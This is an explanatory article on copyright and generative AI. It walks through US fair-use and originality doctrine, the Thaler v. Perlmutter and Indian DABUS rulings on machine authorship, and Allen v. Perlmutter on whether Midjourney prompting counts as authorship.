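# Odd Results in Copyright Law: Who Owns AI-Generated Work and When Creative Work May Be Used to Train AI

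## Authorship, copying and fair use: the rules the cases turn on

Copyright lets the creator of a book, picture, song, film or computer program control, for a limited time, who may copy it. Legislatures wrote it for human authors, and for copies that people read, look at or hear. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or code on request, fits that design badly. It is often unclear who, if anyone, owns what the software produces, and it is unclear when a developer may copy existing works to build it without asking their owners. Judges have mostly had to answer both questions with rules older than the technology, and some of the answers strike many people as strange. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) described dozens of US lawsuits over AI training then heading for decisive rulings, so the American rules come first here.

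### What copyright protects

Section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a lasting form, whether on paper, on film or in a medium invented later. The House committee behind the section explained that a work needs neither novelty nor artistic merit to be original. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test that American courts still apply. The author must have created the work independently, and the work must show at least a small degree of creativity, as even a child's drawing or a dull business letter does.

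In *Feist*, the Court held that copying listings from a telephone directory did not infringe copyright, even though compiling them had taken real work. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 listings. Feist, which published directories covering wider areas, offered to pay 11 telephone companies for their listings. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings without permission. Of the 46,878 entries in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Court reasoned that names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, that a person who discovers a fact has not created it, and that putting subscribers in alphabetical order is not creative. It rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected such collections as a reward for the labour in them.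 A compiler can own an original selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts themselves.

By the same reasoning, copyright protects an author's particular expression of an idea but leaves the idea itself, along with facts and styles, free for anyone to use. In the Court's example, other writers could repeat the historical events in President Gerald Ford's autobiography, but Ford could stop them from copying his descriptions of public figures. Section 102 also excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, which matters a good deal for software. The distinction between idea and expression can be hard to apply. A novel's plot falls somewhere between a bare idea and the words on the page, and an owner can win against a copy that changes many of the words if enough of the protected expression remains.

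### Who owns a work first

Copyright belongs at first to the author under section 201 of the Copyright Act, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*. The author is usually the person who made the work, and under the human authorship requirement must be a person. The author can sell or license the rights, but a sale takes effect only if the author signs a written document.

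Works made for hire are the major exception. When an employee creates something as part of the job, Congress has made the employer the author, even if the employer is a company. The rule also covers commissioned work, but only if the work is of a kind listed in the statute, such as a contribution to a film or a magazine, and the parties have agreed in a signed document that it is made for hire. A publisher therefore owns a staff illustrator's drawings from the moment they exist, while a freelancer who draws the same pictures may well own them.

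Whether a work is made for hire also affects how long the copyright lasts and whether the author can reclaim it. Copyright in an individual's work lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Because a company has no natural lifespan, Congress gave works made for hire a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Individual authors who sign away their rights can generally reclaim them after about 35 years, but no one can do this with a work made for hire.

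### Why copying matters and learning does not

A copyright owner has the exclusive rights to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and adapt it. Someone who does any of these things without permission or a defence infringes copyright, and the owner can often claim statutory damages, a sum for each work, without proving any loss. Reading a work and learning from it are not among these exclusive rights, so a person who borrows thrillers from a library for ten years and then writes one owes their authors nothing, provided the new book does not reproduce their expression.

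Computers complicate this arrangement because they cannot read anything without copying it. Whether a brief copy counts depends on how long it lasts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) compares two appeals court rulings. In one, a program loaded into a computer's working memory counted as a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose faults. In the other, small pieces of a television stream held in a buffer did not count because each stayed there for no more than 1.2 seconds. Deleting a copy later does not undo the infringement. At this first step, it also matters little whether a person ever looked at the copy.

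But resemblance alone does not make a work infringing. In *Feist*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and happen to write the same poem. Both poems are original, so each poet owns a copyright and neither infringes the other's. An owner who sues must therefore prove copying, usually by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something very similar. Rural's four invented subscribers were unusually clear proof, because nobody gathering the listings independently could have found them.

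### Fair use, and what Europe has instead

Fair use is the main American defence for copying without permission. Judges developed it case by case, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, in 1976. The defendant has to prove it, and the court weighs at least four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
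2. the nature of the work (copying from a factual work is easier to excuse than copying from a novel);
3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. Much of the argument is about whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. This matters because a transformative use does well on the first factor and is less likely to replace the original in the market.

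Google Books is the standard example. Google scanned tens of millions of library books without asking the copyright owners and let the public search the scans. A search listed the books containing the chosen words and showed snippets of the surrounding text, each about an eighth of a page, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Another Page in the Google Books Saga* (2015). Authors sued, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Google in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). On the first factor, the judges called Google's use transformative because a tool for finding out which books mention a subject has a different purpose from the books themselves. The second factor carried little weight. On the third, copying every page would normally count heavily against Google, but a full-text search needs the full text, and Google limited how much of it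 the public could see. On the fourth, the court accepted that authors might lose some sales because of the snippets, but it thought the snippets too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to be a real substitute for buying the book, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild v. Google*. So a company may sometimes copy an entire work for profit, if the purpose is different enough and little of the work reaches the public.

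The Supreme Court later made the first factor harder to win. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for one use. The magazine paid her $400 and hired Andy Warhol to make a silkscreen from it. Warhol made 15 more works from the photograph, and in 2016 the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed one of them, "Orange Prince", to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000 to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023) recounts that Goldsmith received nothing. The Foundation argued that Warhol had given the image a new meaning, turning a vulnerable young man into a comment on celebrity. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the majority held that this was not enough, because the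 particular use in dispute, the licence to a magazine, was commercial and served substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, a portrait of Prince to run with a story about him. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the majority had badly undervalued what Warhol added.

The justices decided only the first factor and gave no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that hanging the same image in a nonprofit museum might well be fair. For AI, the ruling's lasting contribution may be its method of examining each use separately. The U.S. Copyright Office took that approach to AI training in 2025, concluding that the different uses a developer makes of one work while building and running a system need separate analysis. Its report does not bind the courts, and the administration removed the head of the Office the day after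 the report came out, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*.

European and British law has no open-ended defence like fair use. A 2001 European Union directive, which later directives have extended, lists the exceptions that member states may adopt, and any use outside the list infringes. In Britain, a defendant who relies on the defence of fair dealing must first show that the copying served a purpose Parliament has named, such as private study, criticism, news reporting or parody. If it did, the court then considers whether the copying was fair. A closed list makes it clearer what is allowed. Fair use can accommodate a technology nobody foresaw, but the law may remain uncertain for years (the Google Books case began in 2005). Where the list has no suitable exception, the legislature has to write one,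 and several have done so for AI by passing text and data mining exceptions, which permit copying for computer analysis.

### How a model is trained, and where the copies are

A generative language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. To train it, the developer converts text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and has the model predict each token in a passage from the ones before it. Given a line of *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", the training software checks how likely the model rated "people" after "There are few" and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights reflect general patterns of language. Sometimes they also reflect particular passages, which researchers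 call memorisation. Many image models are trained in a comparable way on pictures with captions. A prompt is the text a user types in, such as a question or a description of a picture. A language model continues the prompt one probable token at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same prompt can produce different results.

Building and using an AI model can involve copying works at several stages. To collect training data, developers download web pages, books, pictures and videos, sometimes from pirate sites, and make more copies when they convert and filter the files. They store the resulting dataset, often keeping it for later projects, and copy it again to faster storage for training. During training, software loads the works in batches, and those copies may last only moments. Some developers train on datasets that others compiled, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Reconceptualizing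 the Reproduction Right in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that these developers might claim to make only temporary copies, which many countries excuse. If the model has memorised a work, the finished weights may amount to a further copy, though developers and copyright owners disagree sharply about this. The model may also reproduce a protected work in its output. These stages affect one another in law. For example, according to *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025), whether an output is fair use can depend on how the developer assembled the training data.

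### What makes a result odd

An odd result follows from a legal rule but clashes with either common sense or the rule's own purpose. *Feist* shows the difference between the two. Rural gathered the listings and Feist took them without paying, which offends an ordinary sense of fairness. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, admitted that this "may seem unfair". She answered that the Constitution allows Congress to grant copyright in order to promote progress in science and the useful arts, and that rewarding labour is secondary. Progress needs facts that everyone can use, so on that view the result serves the rule's purpose quite well, even though it looks odd to common sense. O'Connor also appealed to common sense in support of the result, arguing that a hundred unprotected facts do not change their status because somebody has gathered them in one place.

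Player pianos led to the other kind. In 1908 the Supreme Court held, in *White-Smith v. Apollo*, that a perforated piano roll was not a copy of the song it played, because nobody could read the music from the holes. The decision was defensible given how people then used the word "copy", but it served the purpose of copyright poorly, because manufacturers could sell a composer's music in a popular new form without paying the composer. Congress gave composers a right to payment the following year. When it rewrote the Act in 1976, it protected works in any medium from which a machine could reproduce them, and the House committee described the old distinctions between media as "artificial and largely unjustifiable".

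People can defend a result that merely offends common sense by pointing to the rule's purpose, though they can't defend the piano roll result that way. But people disagree about what that purpose is. American courts speak of a balance between protecting authors and letting others build on their work, and two judges can strike it differently on the same facts. French and German law starts from the author's personal bond with the work, so a result that seems sensible in the United States may seem unjust in France.

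## Thaler v. Perlmutter: a picture with no author

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise* shows railway tracks running through a stone archway among dense greenery. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, says that the Creativity Machine, an AI system he built, made the picture on its own. He has tried for years to win legal recognition for what his systems produce, and has sought patents in 18 jurisdictions, with South Africa the only clear success, according to ThePrint. His American lawsuit over the picture became the main test of the human authorship requirement.

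Thaler applied to the U.S. Copyright Office in 2018 or 2019 (his lawyers and the appeals court give different dates) to register the copyright in the picture. A copyright can exist without registration, but an American owner generally has to apply before suing for infringement. Thaler named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had made the picture. Thaler agreed that it lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that neither the statute nor the case law required any. He asked the Office to reconsider twice, and its Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022, relying on his own statement that no person had contributed creatively.

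He then sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter. In August 2023 the federal district court in Washington ruled against him and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The judge accepted that copyright had adapted to new tools, but wrote that it had never covered work made "absent any guiding human hand". The government's lawyers later quoted that passage to the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). Thaler was by then also claiming that he had instructed and directed the machine, but the judge would not consider this because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Office.

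### Why the appeals court read "author" as human

In March 2025, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Act does not define "author", and Thaler's lawyers relied on a dictionary that defined an author as "one that originates or creates something". Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the three-judge panel, looked instead at how Congress had used the word across the whole Act.

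Millett began with ownership. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property, and a machine cannot. The normal term of copyright depends on the author's lifespan, and machines do not have lives in that sense. When an author dies, the right to take back a copyright the author signed away passes to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren, and a machine has none of these. A transfer needs the owner's signature, which a machine cannot give. Congress protected unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither. Two people become joint authors only if they intend their contributions to form a single work, and machines, she wrote, "do not intend anything". Wherever Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

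Millett conceded that none of these features is essential. People without children can be authors. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books by married American women, although the law did not let them own the copyrights. Millett's argument depends on the provisions taken together.

She found support in the history of the rule. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made work was whether it was "basically one of human authorship". The Office wrote the requirement into its practice manual in 1973, and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act three years later, so the judges inferred that Congress had accepted the Office's reading. They also cited a 1978 report by a commission on new technology that Congress had set up. The commission described a computer as an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter,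 that could do only what someone directed it to do. The court used the report as evidence of what people understood in the 1970s, so it did not matter that the description fits poorly with a system that produces pictures its maker did not foresee.

### Why a company can be an author

Companies pose an obvious difficulty for this reading, because an employer counts as the author of a work made for hire. Thaler argued that "author" therefore could not mean only a human being. Millett replied by pointing to the word "considered" in the Act's provision that the employer "is considered the author". She took this to mean that an employee creates the work and the law immediately passes the rights to the employer. She reasoned that if Congress had thought companies could really be authors, it would have written that the employer *is* the author.

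Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, which would make him the legal author of its picture. The argument failed because the Act protects only "original works of authorship", and this limit also covers works made for hire, so a human being must create the work before an employer can own it. The Review Board had already objected that Thaler and his machine had no contract, and Sauer and colleagues added that a machine cannot take a job or sign an agreement. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, replied in his October 2025 request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, that courts already define "employee" differently in copyright law and labour law, and so could treat the machine as an employee for copyright alone.

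It is doubtful that the word "considered" can support this much of the argument. Emory Law's commentary *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter* dismisses the distinction as "a minor linguistic wrinkle". A company also has several of the attributes on Millett's own list. It can own property, sign through its officers and have a nationality. It has no lifespan or family, but Congress dealt with that in its special rules for works made for hire. The provisions she relied on therefore show that Congress can adapt the Act to a nonhuman author when it wants to.

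The same commentary better defends the result by arguing that one exception does not oblige Congress to make another. Congress had practical reasons for treating companies as authors. If everyone who worked on a film or a computer program owned a share of it, nobody could manage the rights. Until recently, people had also made all the works that companies owned. The legal fiction of company authorship moves authorship from the employee who supplied it to the employer. Treating the Creativity Machine as an author would mean creating authorship that no person had contributed.

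Even so, the outcome looks odd. If Thaler had employed an illustrator to paint the same tracks and archway, he would have been the picture's legal author and owner. Instead he built a machine that made the picture, and on the facts he gave the Office, nobody owns it. Anyone in the United States may print it on a poster and sell it.

Thaler's own choices had a good deal to do with this. His most natural argument was that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the D.C. Circuit never decided whether that was right. The district court had held that he gave up the argument before the Copyright Office, and his opening brief on appeal challenged that finding in a single sentence, which the judges thought was not enough. Abbott later told the Supreme Court that the absence of factual disputes made the case ideal for review, but it also meant that the judges could rule only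 on a machine named as sole author.

Millett added that the rule does not stop people from protecting work they make with AI. The author only has to be a human being, whom she described as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, concluded that the practical effect would be "thin", since an applicant can name a person instead of the machine. The effect may be greater for anyone whose contribution the Copyright Office finds too small, which is the issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

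Abbott also relied on accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. By this rule, Thaler would own whatever his machine produces. Sauer and colleagues accepted that owning the machine might give him any physical copies it made, but section 202 of the Act separates ownership of an object from ownership of the copyright in it. The analogy also assumes that there is a copyright to own, which Thaler had to prove. Unlike a calf, a copyright exists only if the Act creates it.

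### A monkey and a book from the spirits

An earlier American case also involved a creator who was not human. In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia photographed itself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a British wildlife photographer. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals later sued Slater in the monkey's name, claiming that the monkey owned the copyright. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the monkey lacked standing because Congress had not authorised animals to sue under the Copyright Act. The judges did not decide whether Slater or anyone else owned the pictures. They observed that words such as "widow" and "children" in the Act imply human beings, which is close to Millett's method. She cited the case as strongly implying the human authorship requirement, but not as settling it.

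The same court had dealt with a stranger claim in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997). The Foundation published the *Urantia Book*, a religious text that both sides believed had come from celestial beings. Kristen Maaherra distributed copies on computer disk, and when the Foundation sued, she argued that a book by spirits had no human author and so no copyright. The judges agreed that "some element of human creativity must have occurred". They found it in the work of the people who had asked the spirits questions and then selected and arranged the answers, so the Foundation won.

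So a court could require human authorship and still find an owner for a text that nobody claimed to have written. The Foundation relied on what its human members had done with the material. Thaler had chosen what went into his machine, but he told the Copyright Office that no person had made a creative contribution. A copyright like the one in *Urantia* also protects only the selection and arrangement, so it would not have given him ownership of the Creativity Machine's picture.

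### Who needs the incentive

The usual defence of the human authorship requirement, like O'Connor's reasoning in *Feist*, starts from the public benefit that copyright is meant to bring. Millett cited earlier Supreme Court cases that make the same point. Machines "do not respond to economic incentives", she wrote, so the public loses nothing if the law refuses to treat them as authors. She allowed that this might change one day, gave the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example, and thought Congress would have time to deal with it.

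In his petition, Abbott quotes some of the same Supreme Court cases but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that copyright would give an incentive to the people who build, buy and use the machine, not to the machine itself, and that they have less reason to invest if anyone may copy the results for free. Lawrence Lessig, Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and other academics supported him in a brief, where they warned that the rule threatened "American creativity, innovation, and economic growth", according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025).

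Millett replied that people such as Thaler still have an incentive because they can claim copyright in works they make with AI's help. That is true only if the Office accepts that they contributed enough, and it gives no incentive to the owner of a machine that runs unattended. But the evidence that denying copyright discourages such work is weak. Abbott offered forecasts of AI's economic value and did not identify works that people had failed to make because they could not get copyright. He also wrote in his petition that AI-generated work had become "a mainstream activity" since Thaler first applied, and all of that growth took place while the Office was refusing to register such work.

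What kind of odd result the case is depends on which side is right. If owners and users need the incentive, the result defeats the purpose of copyright, as the piano-roll decision did. If machines will produce pictures anyway, copyright would restrict the public and give it nothing in return, and the result merely offends common sense. Judging by what has happened so far, the second view seems more plausible for most pictures that anyone can generate in seconds. It's less obvious for a work that costs a lot to produce or promote.

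The judges thought that any remedy should come from Congress. Millett suggested that Congress had accepted the human-authorship requirement by leaving it alone since 1976, and cited *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the piano-roll case, for the point that such silence can mean acceptance. That precedent was awkward because Congress had quickly acted to undo the decision's effect. The court declined to rule on the Copyright Office's argument that the Constitution itself requires human authors, so Congress can still try to recognize machines as authors by amending the Act.

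Sauer and colleagues urged the Supreme Court in their brief not to take the case. They argued that it raised only a narrow question and that by January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that on 2 March 2026 the Court refused, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force but does not decide whether it was correct.

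### The same picture in India

Thaler had also applied in India in May 2022, this time calling the machine DABUS. When the Indian Copyright Office still had not decided after four years, the Delhi High Court told it to rule, and on 31 August 2026 the Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, rejected the application. The reasons he gave in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) differ sharply from those of the American courts.

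Pandit first found that the picture was original. Nobody had shown that it copied an earlier work, and its arrangement of forms and colours was not the inevitable product of a mechanical process. He did not require a person to have chosen each element. Under a rule in Indian law since 1994, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". British law also has a rule for such works. DABUS is not a person in law, but Thaler is, and Pandit found that he had caused this picture to exist. Thaler had designed and configured the system, trained it on photographs he had taken himself, chosen the thesaurus entries and sentences it learned from, and started the process. Owning the machine would not have been enough without such a link to the picture.

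Thaler's lawyers had pointed out that a company can be the author of a film in India, and at one stage compared DABUS to a Hindu idol, which Indian law can treat as a person able to hold property. Pandit answered that the law had recognised companies and idols as persons before anyone acted for them, but had never recognised DABUS, and that treating software as a new kind of legal person was a matter for Parliament.

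At a hearing in June, Pandit offered to let Thaler name himself as the author. Thaler would agree only if the official register also recorded DABUS as the generator, and Pandit would not accept that condition. Thaler's lawyers argued that naming a human author would credit that person with a picture they had not directly made and might not have had the skill to make. Thaler can still apply again under his own name. India was thus willing to give the picture an owner, but only by treating Thaler as its author, which he insists he is not.

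In *Originality Without Authorship* (2026), the Indian law students Nanda and Subramanian praised Pandit for separating originality from authorship, which they thought the American courts had failed to do. They were less convinced by his account of Thaler's role. Pandit had taken from American cases the idea that an author is the "mastermind" with creative control over a work, then applied it to Thaler, who had started a process and, by his own account, did not control the result. The objection is fair, though Pandit wrote that his conclusion rested only on the Indian statute, under which causing a work to exist is enough to be its author.

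## Allen v. Perlmutter: is prompting authorship?

Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, argues that the person who operates the machine is the author of the picture, an argument that Thaler gave up. His picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, shows women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in a grand theatre, with a vast landscape beyond a large round window. Allen made it in 2022 with Midjourney, a service that generates images from written descriptions, and it won first place in a competition at the Colorado State Fair. The prize outraged artists around the world, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*. In the Copyright Office's view, Allen can own at most his later retouching of the picture, and anyone may copy the rest.

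Each time Allen entered a prompt, Midjourney returned four images. He worked out which of his words had affected the images, reworded the prompt and tried again, at least 624 times in all. He then chose one image, used Photoshop to remove flaws such as a crack in the floor and a misshapen tower, and enlarged it with Gigapixel AI. Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, estimated the time at about 114 hours, assuming one minute for each set of images to appear and ten minutes for him to study it.

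### The refusals and the lawsuit

Allen applied to register the picture in September 2022, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The examiner knew about Midjourney from the news and asked how he had made the picture. Allen described the kinds of instruction he had given, such as the subject, tone and use of colour, but would not reveal the wording, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. The examiner offered to consider registering his own contributions if he added a short disclaimer excluding what Midjourney had generated. He declined. The Office refused the application in December 2022 and again in June 2023, and its Review Board issued the final refusal that September.

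The Office was less consistent about Allen's edits. In June 2023 it accepted that his Photoshop work contained enough original authorship to register. Three months later, the Review Board said in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023) that it did not have enough information to decide. Allen had filled the erased areas with Photoshop's content-aware tools, which can generate replacements with little user input, and the Office does not usually count repairs and sharpening as authorship. By January 2026 the government's lawyers were telling the court that he could "likely" have registered the picture if he had accepted the disclaimer.

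Allen sued in September 2024 and told the court that other people were freely exploiting the picture. A man in Australia had put the whole image into an artwork and written on Facebook that this was not theft because Allen had never owned the rights. Someone else was selling a reproduction on Etsy. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen's lawyer asked to withdraw in April 2025 over unpaid bills, and that Allen hired Thaler's lawyer within days. That August, Allen asked Judge William Martínez to rule in his favour without a trial, and in January 2026 the Office made the same request for itself. The judge had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July.

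### Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde

Allen relies heavily on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The photographer, Napoleon Sarony, sued a printing company that had copied the portrait. The company argued that a photograph was only a mechanical record of whatever stood in front of the camera, and so had no author. The Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and found that Sarony qualified because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression on Wilde's face.

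IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reported that Allen compared himself to Sarony in his August 2025 motion. He argued that he had a picture in mind, made hundreds of decisions to realise it and used a machine to carry them out. *Feist* requires only a little creativity, and the Office had never called the picture unoriginal. Allen also accused the Office of a double standard, since photographers own the copyright in pictures that depend on luck. In 1951 a federal appeals court had suggested that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the result as his own.

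The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) does not object to the use of machines. It argues that Sarony was the author because the features that made the portrait original came from him, and that nothing in Allen's account of his prompts was equivalent to posing the sitter or arranging the drapery. The copyist at least made the slip himself, whereas Allen wanted to adopt expression that Midjourney had produced.

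They compared him instead to a collector who commissions a painting, looks at several attempts and accepts one. In one case they cited, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform. In another, a house builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The courts held that neither was an author, because each had supplied ideas for somebody else to turn into code or drawings. But a man who gave a printer a set of maps and detailed directions for combining them could be the author of the result, because the printer only transcribed what the man had decided.

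Allen prefers to compare himself to a film director who asks a cameraman for another take 624 times. Which comparison is closer depends on how many of the visible details he decided. He did not claim to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or the position of the lights, which favours the Office. But the commission comparison explains only part of the result, because a commissioned painting still has an author, the painter. Midjourney cannot be an author, for the reasons given in *Thaler*, so if Allen is not the author, nobody owns the copyright.

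His complaint about photographers is harder to dismiss. Someone who photographs a passing scene also leaves most of it to chance, and may own very little of the result. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a photographer had captured a girl riding on her father's shoulders outside a church. The appeals court held that his copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, or the church against a blue sky. Yet the Office does not make photographers disclaim such things when they register, because its rules exempt obvious material and facts. A viewer knows that the photographer did not create the church, but cannot tell from Allen's picture who chose the dresses, so it is reasonable to ask him about them. Even so, the photographer gets a certificate for the whole picture and has to argue about its scope only if somebody sues.

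### The Copyright Office's test

In January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, the U.S. Copyright Office published its general approach in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). It concluded that existing law was adequate. Copyright depends mainly on whether a person had enough control over the expressive elements of the output, which the Office decides case by case. Someone who uses AI only as an aid to her own work keeps her copyright, but someone who leaves the expression to the system does not. The Office found that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control.

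Much of the evidence concerns how little a prompt determines about the resulting image. The government's lawyers showed the court twelve images that Midjourney had generated from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All were green ceramic owls, but they differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A request for a white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned in its guide that a prompt for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image that included a cake.

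Unpredictability alone does not rule out authorship. A painter who flings paint at a canvas cannot foresee every splash, but she picks the colours and makes each throw. The lawyers used the variation between outputs as evidence that the system, not the user, had determined the details.

Users can still own other contributions. An illustrator who feeds a pencil drawing into the system keeps her rights in whatever parts of the drawing remain visible in the output. Users can also own a creative selection or arrangement of generated material, and any creative changes they later make to it. The copyright covers only what the person contributed. The same principles apply to generated text, music and code.

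The Office's conclusion about prompts may not last, because it was based on the technology of the time. Its lawyers told the court that Allen's case did not concern models released from early 2025, which can revise an image step by step in response to plain English. As systems follow instructions more closely, examples like the missing ear will be weaker evidence.

The lawyers had another argument, which should hold up better over time. Any written description of a complex picture leaves out many of the things a viewer sees, and the system has to supply them. But someone who corrects an image detail by detail over a long session may end up deciding most of what is in it, and it's hard to see why that person's control should matter less than Sarony's. A Chinese court has already accepted prompting as authorship in *Li v. Liu*.

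### A comic book and a piece of cheese

The Office had dealt with Midjourney before, in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by the artist Kris Kashtanova. The Office registered the comic in 2022, then discovered that Kashtanova had generated the pictures with Midjourney, using what Kashtanova described as "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers the text and the selection and arrangement of words and images, but not the images themselves. A T-shirt maker may therefore copy a generated picture of Zarya from a panel and sell it, although a rival publisher may not reprint the comic.

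*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is closer to Allen's picture because it is one image with no text. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, started from a generated picture and had the software regenerate one marked area at a time, about 35 times in all, keeping the versions he liked. The Office first refused registration, then in January 2025 registered the image for his selection and arrangement of the generated parts. He drew none of the parts and does not own them individually, but he can object if someone copies the composition.

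Keirsey's registration looks odd beside Allen's refusal, because Allen chose from roughly 2,500 images and Keirsey from a much smaller number of patches. The difference is that Allen picked one finished image, while Keirsey arranged the patches he chose. Allen conceded in his own motion that choosing one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. Keirsey was more like a person who sets many shells in a pattern, and *Feist* allows a compiler to own a pattern if it is original. The distinction follows from the rule, but it also depends on which software the artist had. As the government's lawyers pointed out, in 2022 Allen could only accept each image whole or reject it and try again.

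### Three pictures of a harbour

Suppose a woman takes a quick snapshot of a harbour at dusk with her phone. Her copyright covers only what she contributed, chiefly the angle, the framing and perhaps the moment she chose, and not the boats, the lighthouse or the idea of photographing them. Another visitor can take almost the same picture from the same spot, but a postcard company cannot print hers without permission.

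She then spends three weeks entering 600 prompts to get a more beautiful picture of a harbour from an image generator. In the Office's view, she owns no copyright in the result, so the postcard company can print it. She may own the wording of a prompt if it is creative enough to count as a piece of writing, but that only stops people from copying her words.

Finally she takes a generated harbour, paints three fishing boats into it by hand, removes a lamp post and sharpens the sky. She owns the copyright in the boats, provided they show a little creativity. The other edits probably give her no copyright. The postcard company would infringe if it printed the finished picture with her boats in it, but it could paint over them, or use the untouched version if it found one. Someone who sees only the finished picture can't tell which parts she has copyright in.

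Most people think the second picture is the one that deserves protection, because she worked hardest on it and cared about every detail. The best defence of the result is that she contributed a little expression to the snapshot and the third picture. Allen and the Office disagree about whether she contributed any to the second.

### Effort, token edits and disclosure

The Office responds to the 114 hours as the Supreme Court responded to Rural in *Feist*, by saying that labour does not earn a copyright. The appeals court whose rulings bind judges in Colorado took the same position in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), where Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that even skilled and creative labour does not guarantee protection for the product. The rule also helps casual photographers, who would own no copyright in their photos if protection depended on effort.

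The government's lawyers went further and argued, less convincingly, that needing hundreds of attempts shows a lack of control. A photographer may take hundreds of frames to get one good one, and nobody treats that as proof that she is not the author. Allen said that he had learned from each round which words Midjourney responded to and had developed his own technique for writing prompts, which suggests he was gaining control. The lawyers answered that nothing in the record showed that the first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney processed the last. That may be so, but they had influenced how Allen wrote it. His main difficulty is that he kept the prompts secret, so neither the Office nor the judge can compare the final one with the picture.

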